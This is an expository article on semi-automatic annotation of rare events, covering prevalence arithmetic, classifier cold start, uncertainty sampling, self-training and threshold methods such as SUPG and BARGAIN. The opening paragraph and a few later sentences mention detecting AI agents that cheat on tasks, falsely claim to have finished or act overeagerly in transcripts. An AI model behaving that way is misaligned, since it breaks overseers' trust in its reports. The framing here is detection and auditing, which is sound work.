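# Semi-automatic annotation of rare events: classifier proposals and partial human verification

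## The pipeline, and why rare events are expensive to label

In semi-automatic annotation, software proposes labels for data and a person confirms or corrects them. It is most useful when the target event is rare, such as the call of one bird species in months of forest recordings, a few abnormal spikes in a long brain recording, or hate speech against one religious group among tens of thousands of comments. More recently, researchers have applied it to transcripts of AI agents, which record each step a language model took while working on a task with software tools. The event there might be cheating on the task or falsely claiming to have finished it. When an event appears in one item out of several hundred, a person who reads everything spends nearly all their time on items that do not contain it.

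Some projects still have people inspect every image. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent eight months inspecting 423,798 driving images for 90 kinds of rare object and scene, such as a horse, a wheelbarrow or a fire engine. They spent more than a minute on each image on average, and each image had at least two reviews. A single pass at one minute per image would take about 7,000 hours. Even so, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images. The team wanted to test how well search methods find rare objects, so they chose not to filter the images with software first, which might have discarded the hard cases. Recovering those cases would have required annotating the discarded images as well.

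Most projects settle for a method that takes less work, and they have done so in several fields. *A survey of image labelling for computer vision applications* (Sager, Janiesch and Zschech, 2021) covered 127 publications on image-labelling software from 1999 to 2019 and counted 26 that support semi-automated labelling. For text, *Reducing Annotation Effort on Unbalanced Corpus based on Cost Matrix* (Luo, Litman and Chan) cites work from 2000 onwards on "pre-annotation", where software labels a whole body of text and people then correct it. In *Applying Cooperative Machine Learning to Speed Up the Annotation of Social Signals* (2018), annotators of recorded conversations corrected the stretches that software had marked as speech or as fillers. Saving time is the usual motive, but according to *LongCap* (2026), which describes the labelling of long audio recordings, proposals also help people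 notice the less salient events that unaided listeners often miss.

### The arithmetic of a rare event

Suppose an archive holds 100,000 items, of which 200 contain the event. The event's prevalence, the share of all items that contain it, is then 0.2%. (These numbers are invented, but real projects deal with even rarer events.) A classifier, meaning any procedure that scores each item by how likely it is to contain the event, runs on the whole archive. The 1,000 items that score above a chosen threshold are flagged, and 150 of them contain the event.

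| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 found | 850 false alarms | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 50 missed | 98,950 correctly passed over | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

This table gives three measures, each with a different denominator. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real events that the classifier flags (150 of 200, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of event-free items that it flags (850 of 99,800, or about 0.85%), and specificity is one minus this rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real events (150 of 1,000, or 15%).

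It may look odd that a classifier can be wrong on fewer than one in a hundred event-free items and still produce seventeen false alarms for every three real events. The reason is that there are so many event-free items to be wrong about. Precision follows from the other quantities:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

At the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 91% if 10% of items contained the event and under 2% if 0.02% did. A precision figure from one archive therefore means little in another where the event is more or less common.

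Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier gets right, is misleading here. The classifier in the table correctly labels 150 events and 98,950 non-events, so its accuracy is 99.1%. A classifier that flags nothing finds no events, but its accuracy is higher, at 99.8%, because it is right about all 99,800 non-events.

Someone who reads items at random finds about one event per 500, so finding 150 events takes about 75,000 readings. Checking only the items a classifier flags finds the same number in 1,000 readings, even though 85% of the flagged items are false alarms. This reduces the reading by a factor of 75, which is the precision (15%) divided by the prevalence (0.2%).

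### From a definition to an error estimate

A pipeline of this kind starts by turning a concept into a written definition that different people would apply in the same way. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI-generated data in economics, treats this as a separate stage between choosing what to measure and measuring it at scale. One of its examples is economic policy uncertainty in newspaper articles. A language model can draft many plausible rubrics for this concept, each with a slightly different boundary, but it cannot determine which one answers the research question. The definition also has to specify what counts as one item. Luo and colleagues used single utterances, while *All Thresholds Barred* (Navine, Denton and colleagues, 2024), a study of bird calls, used five-second windows of its recordings.

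The classifier then takes the definition and the list of items and returns a score for every item. Scoring takes little compute, so there is no need to skip any. Getting a classifier is harder, because most kinds learn from labelled examples, and examples of a rare event are scarce. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) points out that at a prevalence of 1%, labelling 1,000 random documents yields around ten examples. At 0.2%, it would yield two. Projects usually find their first examples some other way, often by keyword search.

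A threshold then divides the scored items into a flagged set for people to check and a much larger unflagged set. Luo and colleagues, who looked for expressions of uncertainty in transcripts of student engineering teams, moved this boundary by changing how much worse a miss counted than a false alarm during training. When the two counted as equally bad, the classifier flagged 11.4% of utterances and recall was 67%. When a miss counted as twenty times worse, it flagged 20.7% and recall rose to 91%, leaving 19 of 221 events missed. Precision fell only from 83% to 62%, which was a good trade for them, but events made up 14% of their data. When events are rare, there is much less room to raise recall by flagging more. The second setting had a false positive rate of 9.1%. At the same rates, people checking the archive of 100,000 items would face roughly 9,000 false alarms for 182 real events,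 a precision of about 2%.

In verification, a person decides whether each flagged item, and perhaps a few unflagged ones, really contains the event. Navine and colleagues allowed a verdict of positive, negative or unsure. The effort varies a great deal between items. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review of 164 studies, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) note that a clear call from a target species takes seconds to confirm, while an ambiguous one may need extensive analysis. Partial verification means that people check only part of the data, usually most of the flagged items and few or none of the unflagged ones.

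The verdicts can serve as new training examples for the classifier, which then scores the archive again, and the cycle repeats. Yang, López and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Automated Annotation of Signal Events in Clinical EEG Data*, built their first models this way. An expert labelled 100 ten-second segments of brain recordings, pilot models used these to locate more events, people reviewed the results, and the team repeated the process until the models were decent. The rarest event, spikes and sharp waves, ended up with 643 labelled seconds against 53,726 of background. Later they removed the human review and trained the models on their own most confident labels. Performance improved by about two percentage points when they limited how many new labels each round added, and it kept falling when they left the confidence threshold unchanged.

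Many of the wildlife studies that McEwen and colleagues reviewed stopped labeling when a fixed budget ran out. Stopping once the classifier reaches a target performance is better in principle, but it requires labeling a separate set of items to measure performance.

That separate set leads to the last stage, estimating the errors. This stage uses the scored archive and an audit sample, which is a set of items drawn at random with known probabilities and checked by people. Because the probabilities are known, each checked item can stand in for others that nobody checked. For example, if one unflagged item in a hundred goes into the sample, each event found among them counts as a hundred events. The stage produces estimates of recall, the false positive rate and prevalence, preferably with margins of error. Audit samples can be very small. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings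 with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked ten transcripts for each of three judges (language models that label transcripts by a written rubric). The transcripts were drawn from positive, negative and borderline verdicts, and the results were weighted back to the full set. The paper presents this as a way to detect substantial miscalibration, and ten transcripts per judge could hardly support a more precise claim.

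### Three aims that compete for the same checks

If a project can afford 1,000 checks, the best items to check depend on whether it wants to collect events, improve its classifier, or estimate how often the event occurs. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, worked out how the best choice changes with the goal.

When a project's only goal is to find as many events as possible, the item most likely to contain one is the best choice for the last check, but not always for earlier checks. Garnett and colleagues give the example of two items known to share the same label and a third, independent item that is slightly more likely to contain the event. If the chance is 30% for each item in the pair and 40% for the independent item, and two checks remain, starting with the independent item finds 0.7 events on average. Starting with one of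 the pair finds 0.88, because if it contains the event, the other does too, and if it doesn't, the second check can go to the independent item.

Training a classifier requires labels for different items than finding events does. The most common method, uncertainty sampling, picks items to which the current classifier gives a probability close to one half, because their labels help most in placing the decision boundary. These items may include few real events. Conversely, Garnett and colleagues observe that a search can find many events and still produce a classifier that is wrong about large parts of the data.

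When the aim is to estimate the total number of events, a check is useful to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about that total. Garnett and colleagues use a probability model to choose checks on this basis. Their method depends on the model being roughly right about unchecked items, which is often in doubt when events are rare. A random audit sample avoids this assumption but requires more checking.

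Checks made for one aim serve the others badly. McEwen and colleagues warn that error rates computed on items picked for being uncertain are too high, because those items are the hard ones, and that a threshold tuned on them does not carry over to the rest of the data. They advise separate labelling budgets for training and validation, and found that the studies they reviewed almost never counted the labels needed for validation. They also found that many wildlife projects mainly want to confirm as many detections as they can in limited time, a goal the textbook account of model training does not cover.

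Counting flags is no substitute for measuring either. The share of items that a classifier flags is

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

and, as Navine and colleagues stress, only a perfect classifier guarantees that it equals the prevalence. In the archive of 100,000 items the flag rate is 1%, five times the truth. Counting only the flagged events that people have confirmed gives 0.15%, which is a quarter too low.

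### What the flagged items leave unknown

If people check all 1,000 flagged items without error, they find 150 real events and learn that precision is 15%. They still do not know recall, because it also depends on the 50 events in the table's other row, among the unflagged items that nobody has checked. Recall would be 100% if the unflagged items contained no events, and 13% if they contained 1,000. The flagged items and their verdicts would be the same in both cases, so checking them cannot reveal recall.

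Luo and colleagues could report that their method missed 19 events only because trained coders had already labelled every utterance in the test set. In ordinary use no such labels exist, and as they acknowledge, people cannot correct the misses without going through all the data. In *Towards Objective Gastrointestinal Auscultation* (2026), an expert who reviewed automatic labels of bowel sounds removed or merged about 12% of the detected events. That is reassuring about the detections, but it doesn't show how many sounds the software missed. For AI agents, *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the related complaint that research on language-model judges mostly reports how well they agree with people, and much less often what they miss.

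Missed events often differ from the found ones, so the found ones can't stand in for them. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception with the keyword "birth control", which looks precise but returns coverage that leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives. They also trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, starting from hateful comments about Muslims only. With a common form of uncertainty sampling, the finished classifier found 2% of the test comments aimed at other religions. Another method of choosing what to label raised this to 55% with no significant loss in the overall score, so a gap that large is avoidable, but the overall score would not have revealed it.

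Reading a random sample of the unflagged items is likely to find few missed events, because events are even rarer there than in the full set. The classifier has already taken out most of them, leaving 50 among 99,000 items, or one in 1,980. A person who reads 1,000 unflagged items, as many as the classifier flagged, would find about 0.5 events on average.

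## How the classifier proposes candidate events

In the archive of 100,000 items, the classifier puts 150 of the 200 events among its 1,000 highest scores. No project starts with a ranking that good, because at first it has only a written definition of the event and perhaps a handful of positives (items known to contain the event). Most classifiers need more positives than that for training, but finding more requires a decent classifier. Machine-learning researchers call this the cold-start problem.

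### Getting a first ranking

For text, keyword search takes the least effort. Someone lists words that tend to accompany the event, reads the hits and keeps those that contain it. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) describes a looser version, in which annotators look for rare examples with a search engine or any other outside tool. This may take more effort than labelling an item already on the screen, but it is worthwhile when random items almost never contain the event. The drawback is the skew already seen in the search for "birth control". Silcock and Löwe argue that every shortcut has this problem, because only random sampling is unbiased. The project can't correct the skew directly because it doesn't know which kinds of event are missing. If it did, it could search for them.

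How much the skew matters depends on the material. Besides hate speech, Silcock and Löwe tested news articles, with a target class of world news and sport at a prevalence of 1%. They started with 50 positives, all world news. After 1,000 more labels, all eight active-learning methods produced classifiers that found 86–91% of the sports articles. Sport seems easy to recognise once a few examples have been found, which isn't true of hate speech against different religions.

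Another option is a detector already trained for a similar purpose. In *Exploiting Proximity Search and Easy Examples to Select Rare Events*, Kang, Derhacobian and colleagues tried two of these on about six months of video of flowering plants, cut into roughly 8 million two-second clips. They wanted to find every clip with a hummingbird visit, which can take up less than 0.2% of the video. Of the 1,000 clips that a general object detector scored highest for "bird", 10% showed a hummingbird, compared with 3% for a detector built for wildlife. A random sample of 1,000 clips would have contained one or two, so either detector could supply the first positive examples.

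Finding all the birds this way would be impractical. To reach every bird clip known at the time, a person would have had to check 98% of the first detector's ranking and 99% of the second's. Each percentage depends entirely on the worst-ranked known clip, however, and the figure for the best model the team trained itself was also 99%. These results are a reason not to rely on any ranking alone, more than a reason to avoid ready-made detectors in particular.

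Projects can also rank items by their similarity to a seed example. *The Search for Squawk* (Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for animal sounds. Before the first search, a network trained on birdsong from around the world converts each five-second window of audio into an embedding, a list of 1,280 numbers that is similar for similar sounds. An ecologist then supplies one example of the call, the computer ranks all windows by how closely their embeddings match it, and the ecologist labels the top of the list. An ordinary computer can compare over a million windows per second, or about 1,500 hours of audio. The system then trains a simple linear classifier on these labels, usually in less than a minute. The next round of labelling mixes the classifier's top-scoring windows with others from across the range of scores, which gives the ecologist some chance of finding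 calls unlike the first example.

A project that has no examples of an event can fall back on anomaly detection, in which a model learns what ordinary data look like and flags data that differ. *Uncovering Anomalous Events for Marine Environmental Monitoring via Visual Anomaly Detection* (Weihl, Novak and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models on underwater video and found that performance varied widely, depending heavily on the amount of training data and on how much the normal scene varied. An unusual frame also may not contain the event the project is looking for.

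Some researchers start training with artificial examples. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) generated pairs of passages in which one reworks the other, and trained a model on them before anyone had annotated a real pair. Such examples are correct by construction, but they cover only the kinds of reuse their designers thought of.

### Making a miss cost more than a false alarm

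A classifier trained in the ordinary way treats its two kinds of error as equally bad, so it tends to flag very little when events are scarce. Cost-sensitive training changes the exchange rate. Suppose a miss costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, and an item has probability *p* of containing the event. Passing over the item has an expected cost of *c* × *p*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so flagging is cheaper whenever

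*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

With equal costs, the item needs a probability above 50%. When a miss costs twenty times as much, 4.8% is enough.

Luo and colleagues raised recall from 67% to 91% by giving different weights to the training examples. Their classifier checked each utterance for listed words and phrases such as "I guess" or "not sure", many of them from their annotators' guidebook. They trained it on 12,331 utterances from meetings of scientists on a Mars rover mission and then applied it to the student engineers. Most of the gain had come by a weight of five, when recall was 83% and 16% of utterances were flagged. Raising the weight from fifteen to twenty changed nothing. The events still missed at that point may have contained few of the listed words, which weighting cannot correct.

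They also checked whether the misses affected their research. An earlier analysis using fully manual labels had found that speakers become more uncertain just before they use an analogy. With a cost of five or more, the semi-automatic labels reproduced this finding. With equal costs, the rise in uncertainty was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

With the same cost ratio, the classifier proposes a much smaller share of items when events are rarer. In the student data, where 14% of utterances were positive, a cut-off of 4.8% is below the average utterance's probability of being positive. In an archive with 0.2% prevalence, an item must be 24 times as likely as average to be positive to reach the same cut-off. The cost ratio therefore has to increase as events become rarer.

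### When the least certain items are the wrong ones to label

After the first ranking, the project labels some items, retrains the classifier and ranks again. It usually chooses these items by uncertainty sampling, which picks those whose predicted probability of containing an event is closest to 50%. If the predicted probabilities were accurate, about half of the chosen items would contain an event, so this would be a very good way to find events. According to *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022), active learning usually needs fewer labels than random sampling, probably because the classes are more evenly mixed near the decision boundary than elsewhere.

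An early classifier's predictions are inaccurate, though, because it has been trained on only a handful of positives and places its boundary badly. With 500 event-free items for every event, a badly placed boundary almost certainly runs through event-free items, so the person labels one negative after another. *GALAXY* (2022) describes this as the typical outcome under extreme imbalance, and according to *Exemplar Guided Active Learning*, the labeling budget may run out before the first rare example appears.

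Rarity alone doesn't make uncertainty sampling fail. In Silcock and Löwe's news data, it worked very well at a prevalence of 1%, finding 219 positives in 1,000 labels, where random sampling would be expected to find about ten. On hate speech, at nearly the same prevalence, it found 69, and the finished classifier found fewer of the neglected subgroups than one trained on random comments (2% against 17%). One difference is that the classifier recognised the target better in the news data. Of the unlabelled articles it assigned to the target class, 50–60% belonged there, compared with only around 10% of the comments. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) argues for uncertainty sampling where the events are very rare matching pairs, because it skips the vast majority of obvious non-matches and collects labels where the model makes mistakes.

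Uncertainty sampling can find plenty of events and still miss entire families of them. Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach illustrate this in *ILAB* with an invented example from intrusion detection. Network activity falls into five families along a single scale. Two are benign and make up 45% and 40% of the data, and three are malicious and make up 10%, 4% and 1%. The first labelled examples probably include the 10% family and miss the 1% family, which lies on the benign side of the scale. The classifier draws its boundary between the second benign family and the malicious ones near it, and annotators are then asked only about items close to that boundary. The 1% family is far from the boundary and confidently misclassified as benign, so annotators never label any of it, however many other items they label.

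ILAB has the expert name each item's family as well as mark it malicious or benign. In the experiments, ten of the 100 items in each round came from uncertainty sampling. The software divided the other 90 among the known families. Half of these were typical members, which keep the training data representative, and half fit their nearest family poorly and might belong to an undiscovered one. The software searched both the predicted-malicious and the predicted-benign items, because an undiscovered family could be in either group.

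Beaugnon and colleagues simulated this on two public data sets, one of PDF files and one of network connections, starting from 20 labels that all came from the largest families. ILAB discovered almost all the families, while uncertainty sampling missed many. But 10% of the examples were malicious, and a clustering program had assigned many of the families, so the test was easier than a search for truly rare events. They also used ILAB on a day of real traffic from 463,913 internet addresses. The 70 malicious examples it started with were all obvious scans (attempts to probe the network for openings). After 1,000 labels, the expert had also found slow scans that made a single connection, scans hidden behind normal connections, and attempts to flood the network, but nobody knows which families remained undiscovered.

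The method that did best on hate speech in Silcock and Löwe's comparison does not need the families to be named. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones and picks the items that look least like anything labelled so far. Of the 101 positives it found, 94 came from the subgroups missing at the start. On the news data, where there was no such gap to correct, it found only 83 positives, compared with 219 for uncertainty sampling.

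### Searching near the events already found

Kang and colleagues gave up on training a good classifier. Their algorithm, EZMODE, is designed only to collect events, and it relies on hard examples often being close to easy ones in the video. For example, a hummingbird that hovers in full view may leave the frame and come back as a blur. In one such pair, their best model ranked the clear view in the 99th percentile of clips and the blurred one in the 91st. Finding the blurred clip by score alone would mean labelling another 8% of the data, or some 640,000 clips, whereas looking a little further along in the video takes a few seconds.

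After a first set of labels, usually from random sampling, EZMODE repeats four steps:

1. The model scores every unlabelled clip, and an expert labels the highest-scoring ones, 1,000 by default.
2. Whenever a clip turns out to show a bird, the expert also labels the clips close to it in time. If one of those shows a bird, the search spreads to its neighbours in turn.
3. The team sets the hard positives aside and retrains the model on the easy ones.
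4. The new model scores the remaining clips.

By the time of the paper, the expert had labelled 61,660 clips, less than 1% of the total. Of these, 7,451 showed birds, or about one in eight, compared with fewer than one in 500 among all clips.

The third step is unusual because hard examples are normally the most useful for training a classifier. To test it, the team trained one model on 310 frames with easily visible birds and another on the same frames plus 210 hard ones. Both models were also trained on the same event-free frames. The team then measured precision among the first 250 clips labelled.

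| Training positives | Ranking only | Ranking plus neighbours in time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 23.6% | 26.4% |
| Easy and hard | 3.2% | 19.6% |

Using ranking alone, the model trained on easy birds found 59 bird clips, while the model trained on hard examples found eight. The gap is much smaller when the expert also searches the neighbours, so the full method removes much of the harm from hard examples. Neighbours matter more further down the list. Among the first 1,000 clips, precision was 25.8% with them and 14.2% without. These results come from one video collection and one pair of models. The paper doesn't investigate why hard examples did worse, but with so few examples, blurred birds may have taught the model to flag blurred background.

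After more than 60,000 labels, Kang and colleagues had found 7,451 bird clips, which they estimate are 56% of all the bird clips in the video, with an interval from 45% to 100%. This interval puts the true total between 7,451 and about 16,600.

The method needs a measure of closeness between items that is separate from the classifier's score. Closeness in time works well for video. For newspaper archives, Kang and colleagues suggest looking at other articles by the same columnist. If events occur independently of one another, nearby items are no more likely than others to contain one.

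### Which labels the machine can supply by itself

A modern classifier learns better from many thousands of labeled items, but a person can label perhaps a thousand. The classifier can label some of its own training data to help fill the gap, though whether this works depends on which labels it supplies.

Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues, in *Learning Rare Category Classifiers on a Tight Labeling Budget*, let the classifier assign only negative labels without human review. Their method starts with five images of a rare category and a large collection in which, in the hardest cases, at most 0.1% of images belong to that category. The program averages the embeddings of the five images and ranks the collection by similarity to that average. A person labels the top ten images, a linear classifier trains on the results and re-ranks the collection, and the person labels the next ten. The program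 also draws images at random from the bottom half of the ranking and records them as negatives. It draws about 100 for every positive found so far and another ten for every human-labelled negative. After every 50 human labels, the deep network that produces the embeddings also trains on everything labelled so far.

Automatic negatives are safe because events are rare. In the archive with 0.2% prevalence, even a random ranking would leave only about 100 events among the bottom 50,000 items, so at most about one automatic negative in 500 would be wrong. But when Mullapudi and colleagues tested methods that also label positives automatically, a substantial share of the positive labels were wrong, even with a 98% confidence threshold. The errors then spread from round to round and distorted the category.

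The person therefore labels the images at the top of the ranking, where the positives are. Once they have found as many positives as negatives, the program switches to uncertainty sampling, because by then the model is good enough for its uncertain predictions to show which images are worth labeling. On 50 categories of plants and animals, 500 human labels per category were enough to match a model trained on all the labels in the data set, but on 20 types of scene, a significant gap remained after 1,000. The five starting images in each category were drawn at random from the known positives. A real project that found its five by keyword would probably start with less varied images.

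Yang and colleagues also used machine-labelled positives, training their models for brain recordings on the models' own most confident labels. After one round of this self-training, the share of spikes and sharp waves that the model detected rose from 41.6% to 49.6%. Results were best when each round enlarged the set of examples by about half. With a fixed confidence threshold, the number of accepted spike labels grew from 30 in the first round to 516 in the second and eventually to 28,307, about 44 times the number in the original set. Accuracy fell from the third round onwards.

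Self-training tends to reinforce whatever the model already finds. It accepts labels for items that look like its existing examples, so the next model becomes more confident about the same kind of event. Unfamiliar kinds of event score low and never enter the training set, except perhaps as background. False alarms can also enter it, because a patient's movement can look much like a spike in these recordings. Yang and colleagues warn that such outliers can pull an entire cluster of similar signals towards the wrong label. They noticed the decline only because they had a separate set of human-labelled recordings, and the model's own confidence would not have revealed it.

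### From scores on windows to events

Documents are already separate items, but recordings have to be divided into windows before they can be scored. The models for brain recordings use one-second windows, and the birdsong system uses five-second windows. An event can be longer or shorter than a window, so a further step has to turn the scores into candidates that a person can check.

The simplest rule gives a clip the highest score of any frame in it, as Kang and colleagues did. This suits brief events, since a bird visible for a fifth of a second would barely change the clip's average score. However, the more frames a clip has, the more likely it is that at least one will produce a false alarm. If each frame had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a 60-frame clip would have a chance of nearly 6%. Neighbouring frames tend to share their errors, so the real increase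 is smaller.

Merging joins adjacent windows that score above a threshold. Suppose six consecutive one-second windows score 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The second and third windows form one candidate, and the fifth forms another. If the rule also bridges one-second gaps, these become a single four-second candidate. Many pipelines then discard candidates that are too short to be real and add context on either side of the rest for the person who checks them.

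These settings change the results even when the classifier stays the same. The same six scores can give three positive windows, two events or one event, and prevalence, precision and recall change accordingly. Dumoulin and colleagues avoid merging by counting windows that contain the call. This is consistent, but it counts a long call that runs across two windows twice and ten short calls inside one window once. Weihl and colleagues found that the rule for selecting frames was important for extracting meaningful segments from mostly uneventful underwater video. Comparing error rates between projects requires knowing the merging rule each one used.

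### Language models as proposers

Since 2025, several teams have replaced the trained classifier with a language model that works from a written description of the event. This largely removes the cold start, because the description takes the place of the first examples.

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, used a language model as a classifier to look for users who expected a chatbot to do something it couldn't, such as open a web page or run code. The model screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming and was told to flag generously. It flagged 754, and people checked all of them. They found at least one such misconception in 450, a precision of 60%.

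Recall is harder to judge. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the team found signs of a misconception in 50, or 10%. Between the two counts, it cut its list from eleven kinds of misconception to the eight clearest. The 450 confirmed cases are only 4% of the conversations screened. The drop could come from the narrower list, from cases the language model missed, or from both.

For driving data, some systems have a language model write a search program instead of reading the data itself. *RefAV* (2025) tests this kind of search with 10,000 plain-language descriptions of interesting and often rare traffic scenes in 1,000 driving logs. In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026), a language model turns a description into code that searches the recorded paths of vehicles and pedestrians. A second model, which can interpret images, handles details that the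 paths don't show. The system runs the code on real logs and uses a summary of the output to repair systematic errors. People can read such a program to see why it proposed a scene, but its results still depend on how the model interprets the wording ("passing" and "overtaking" can imply different conditions) and on recorded paths that are sometimes broken or missing. Reviewing the output also reveals wrong proposals more readily than missed scenes. *SMc2f* (2026) gives the length of each log as 15 seconds, so all 1,000 amount to about four hours of driving, far less than a working fleet records.

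Language models can also be one stage of the older loop. *LAUD* (2025) uses an off-the-shelf language model to start active learning, then trains a specialised one on the resulting labels. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) suggests the reverse order for large text collections, with keywords, embeddings or a small classifier picking out promising documents for a large language model to annotate. This reduces computing costs, but when keywords are used, the language model can again find only events in the documents they select.

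## Deciding how many candidates people must check

In a good ranking, most of the events are near the top, and people must read more items to find each further event. In the archive of 100,000 items, the 1,000 flagged items contain 150 of the 200 events. Suppose the next 4,000 items contain 40 events and the remaining 95,000 contain 10.

| Part of the ranking | Items | Events | Items read per event | Recall so far |
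|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 150 | 7 | 75% |
| Next | 4,000 | 40 | 100 | 95% |
| Rest | 95,000 | 10 | 9,500 | 100% |

Reading 5,000 items finds 95% of the events, and finding the other 5% takes 19 times as much reading. People working on a real archive don't have this table because they don't know how many events remain, so they need another way to decide where to stop.

### Three ways to spend the checks

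The simplest policy is to check every candidate the classifier flags, which takes 1,000 checks in the archive. The number of checks is fixed in advance, but the policy always misses the 50 events below the threshold.

Another policy is to check only the items whose scores fall in a middle band. Liskowski and Schmaus (2026) describe it for database queries in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*. The software accepts every item above an upper threshold, rejects every item below a lower one, and sends the rest for checking. Any false alarms in the final list come from the automatically accepted items, and any missed events from the rejected ones. Raising the upper threshold therefore improves precision and lowering the lower one improves recall, but both changes widen the band and add checks.

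Accepting high-scoring items unchecked works well when there are many of them, which isn't the case with rare events. Suppose the top 100 items in the archive contain 90 events. Accepting those 100 unchecked and checking the next 4,900 gives a final list of 200 items, of which 190 are real events. Checking the top 100 as well would remove all ten false alarms for 2% more work. Almost all the saving in work comes from rejecting low-scoring items, so there is little reason to accept anything unchecked.

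The third policy is to read down the ranking from the top until a stopping rule applies. All three policies need a cut-off in the ranking, and a team that wants to find 90% of the events has to work out where to put it without knowing how many events there are.

### SUPG, a threshold with a stated chance of failure

If people check a random sample and choose the threshold above which 90% of its events lie, they can still miss far more than 10% of the events in the full collection. In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) tested this method over 100 runs and found that recall fell short of the 90% target in up to half of them. In a collection of 50,000 photographs with 50 hummingbirds, recall was sometimes as low as 20%. A random sample from such a collection contains so few events that the threshold depends mostly on which events happen to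 be in the sample.

Their own algorithm, SUPG, works as follows when the target is recall:

1. The classifier scores every item. The user chooses a recall target (say 90%), a budget of checks, and an acceptable probability of failure (say 5%).
2. The program draws items at random for people to check. Nine tenths of the sampling probability is proportional to the square root of the score, and one tenth is spread evenly over all items.
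3. People label the drawn items, and the program weights the labels as in an audit sample, so that items with a small chance of being drawn count for more.
4. The program finds the highest threshold at which weighted recall in the sample reaches the target. It then raises the target to allow for sampling error and looks for the highest threshold that meets the raised target.
5. It returns all items above the final threshold, plus any events that people found below it.

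The raised target in step 4 is

raised target = *U* ÷ (*U* + *L*)

Here *U* is an upper confidence bound on the share of all items that are events scoring above the provisional threshold, and *L* is a lower confidence bound on the share that are events scoring below it. Each bound lies √(2 ln(2/δ)) standard errors from the sample estimate, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. When δ is 5%, this distance is about 2.7 standard errors.

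The square root in step 2 makes an item with a score of 0.81 nine times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.01, rather than 81 times. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the variance of the estimated number of events depends on the sum, over all items, of the score divided by the chance of being drawn. That sum is smallest when the chance is proportional to the square root of the score. Drawing in proportion to the score is no better than drawing uniformly. It finds many more events, but the few found among low-scoring items each get so much weight that they can change the estimate a lot. The evenly spread tenth protects the estimate if the classifier gives real events scores near zero.

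If the scores matched the true rates in the table, 1,000 draws of this kind from the archive would include about 200 from the top 1,000 items, 210 from the next 4,000 and 590 from the rest. People would find about 32 events among them, compared with two in a uniform sample of the same size.

The algorithm guarantees that recall reaches 90% in at least 95% of repeated runs, each with a new random draw. This holds even when the scores are useless, although the returned set may then be most of the archive. The guarantee does not cover precision, which the algorithm only tries to maximize. A user can set a precision target instead of a recall target, but not both, because meeting both might take an unlimited number of checks. The proof applies only as the number of checks grows towards infinity, but Kang and colleagues found that the approximation worked in their tests with more than 100 checks.

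SUPG also still returns a list of candidates. The biologists looking for hummingbirds asked for at least 90% recall and hoped for precision above 20%. At 20% precision, someone who wants only confirmed birds must then check five more clips for each one. The published cost comparison excludes this checking. It is between $80 for 1,000 labels on the photographs, at eight cents each, and $4,000 for labelling all 50,000.

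Those labels also have to come from the archive being annotated. In another test, the team set a threshold using every label in one collection of photographs, then applied it to photographs with added fog. The old threshold reached 54% recall, short of the 95% target. SUPG met the target using new labels from the foggy photographs.

### Too few events for the guarantee

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) objects to the large-sample condition. People usually set thresholds with a few hundred labels, but SUPG's bounds assume a sample large enough for the estimates to follow a normal distribution.

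The archive shows why this is a problem with rare events. About 30 of the 32 events in the SUPG sample come from the top 1,000 items, and about two come from the next 4,000. The threshold for 90% recall lies among those 4,000, so its estimated position depends on about two events. In roughly 12% of samples, all the events would come from the top 1,000, and the sample would include none of the 50 events ranked lower. In another 6%, the sample would include an event from the bottom 95,000, which would count as 160 events in the estimate. Because of these cases, a normal curve describes the estimate's distribution poorly.

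The measured failures are rarer than the objection might suggest. With 400 labels, a 90% recall target and a permitted failure rate of 10%, SUPG's recall fell short on one of eight data sets. To show how severe the failures could be, Zeighami and colleagues relabelled a block of about 100 other photographs in the hummingbird collection as positives. In some versions of the altered collection, SUPG missed its target in more than 75% of runs. This case is extreme because the relabelled photographs outnumbered the real hummingbirds two to one, but a classifier that has learned only one family of events could produce a milder version of the same pattern.

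Their replacement, BARGAIN, uses a test based on betting. Suppose the target is 75% precision. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.25 for every real event among randomly drawn items above the threshold, and by 0.25 for every false alarm. If precision were exactly 75%, the stake would stay the same on average (0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 1), and if precision were lower, it would shrink on average. In either case, the probability that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. If it does reach 10, we can therefore conclude that precision is above 75%, with at most a 10% chance of error. Eleven real events in a row are enough to reach 10, and each false alarm adds about six to the number needed. This example uses fixed multipliers for simplicity, but BARGAIN adjusts the size of each bet using the earlier labels.

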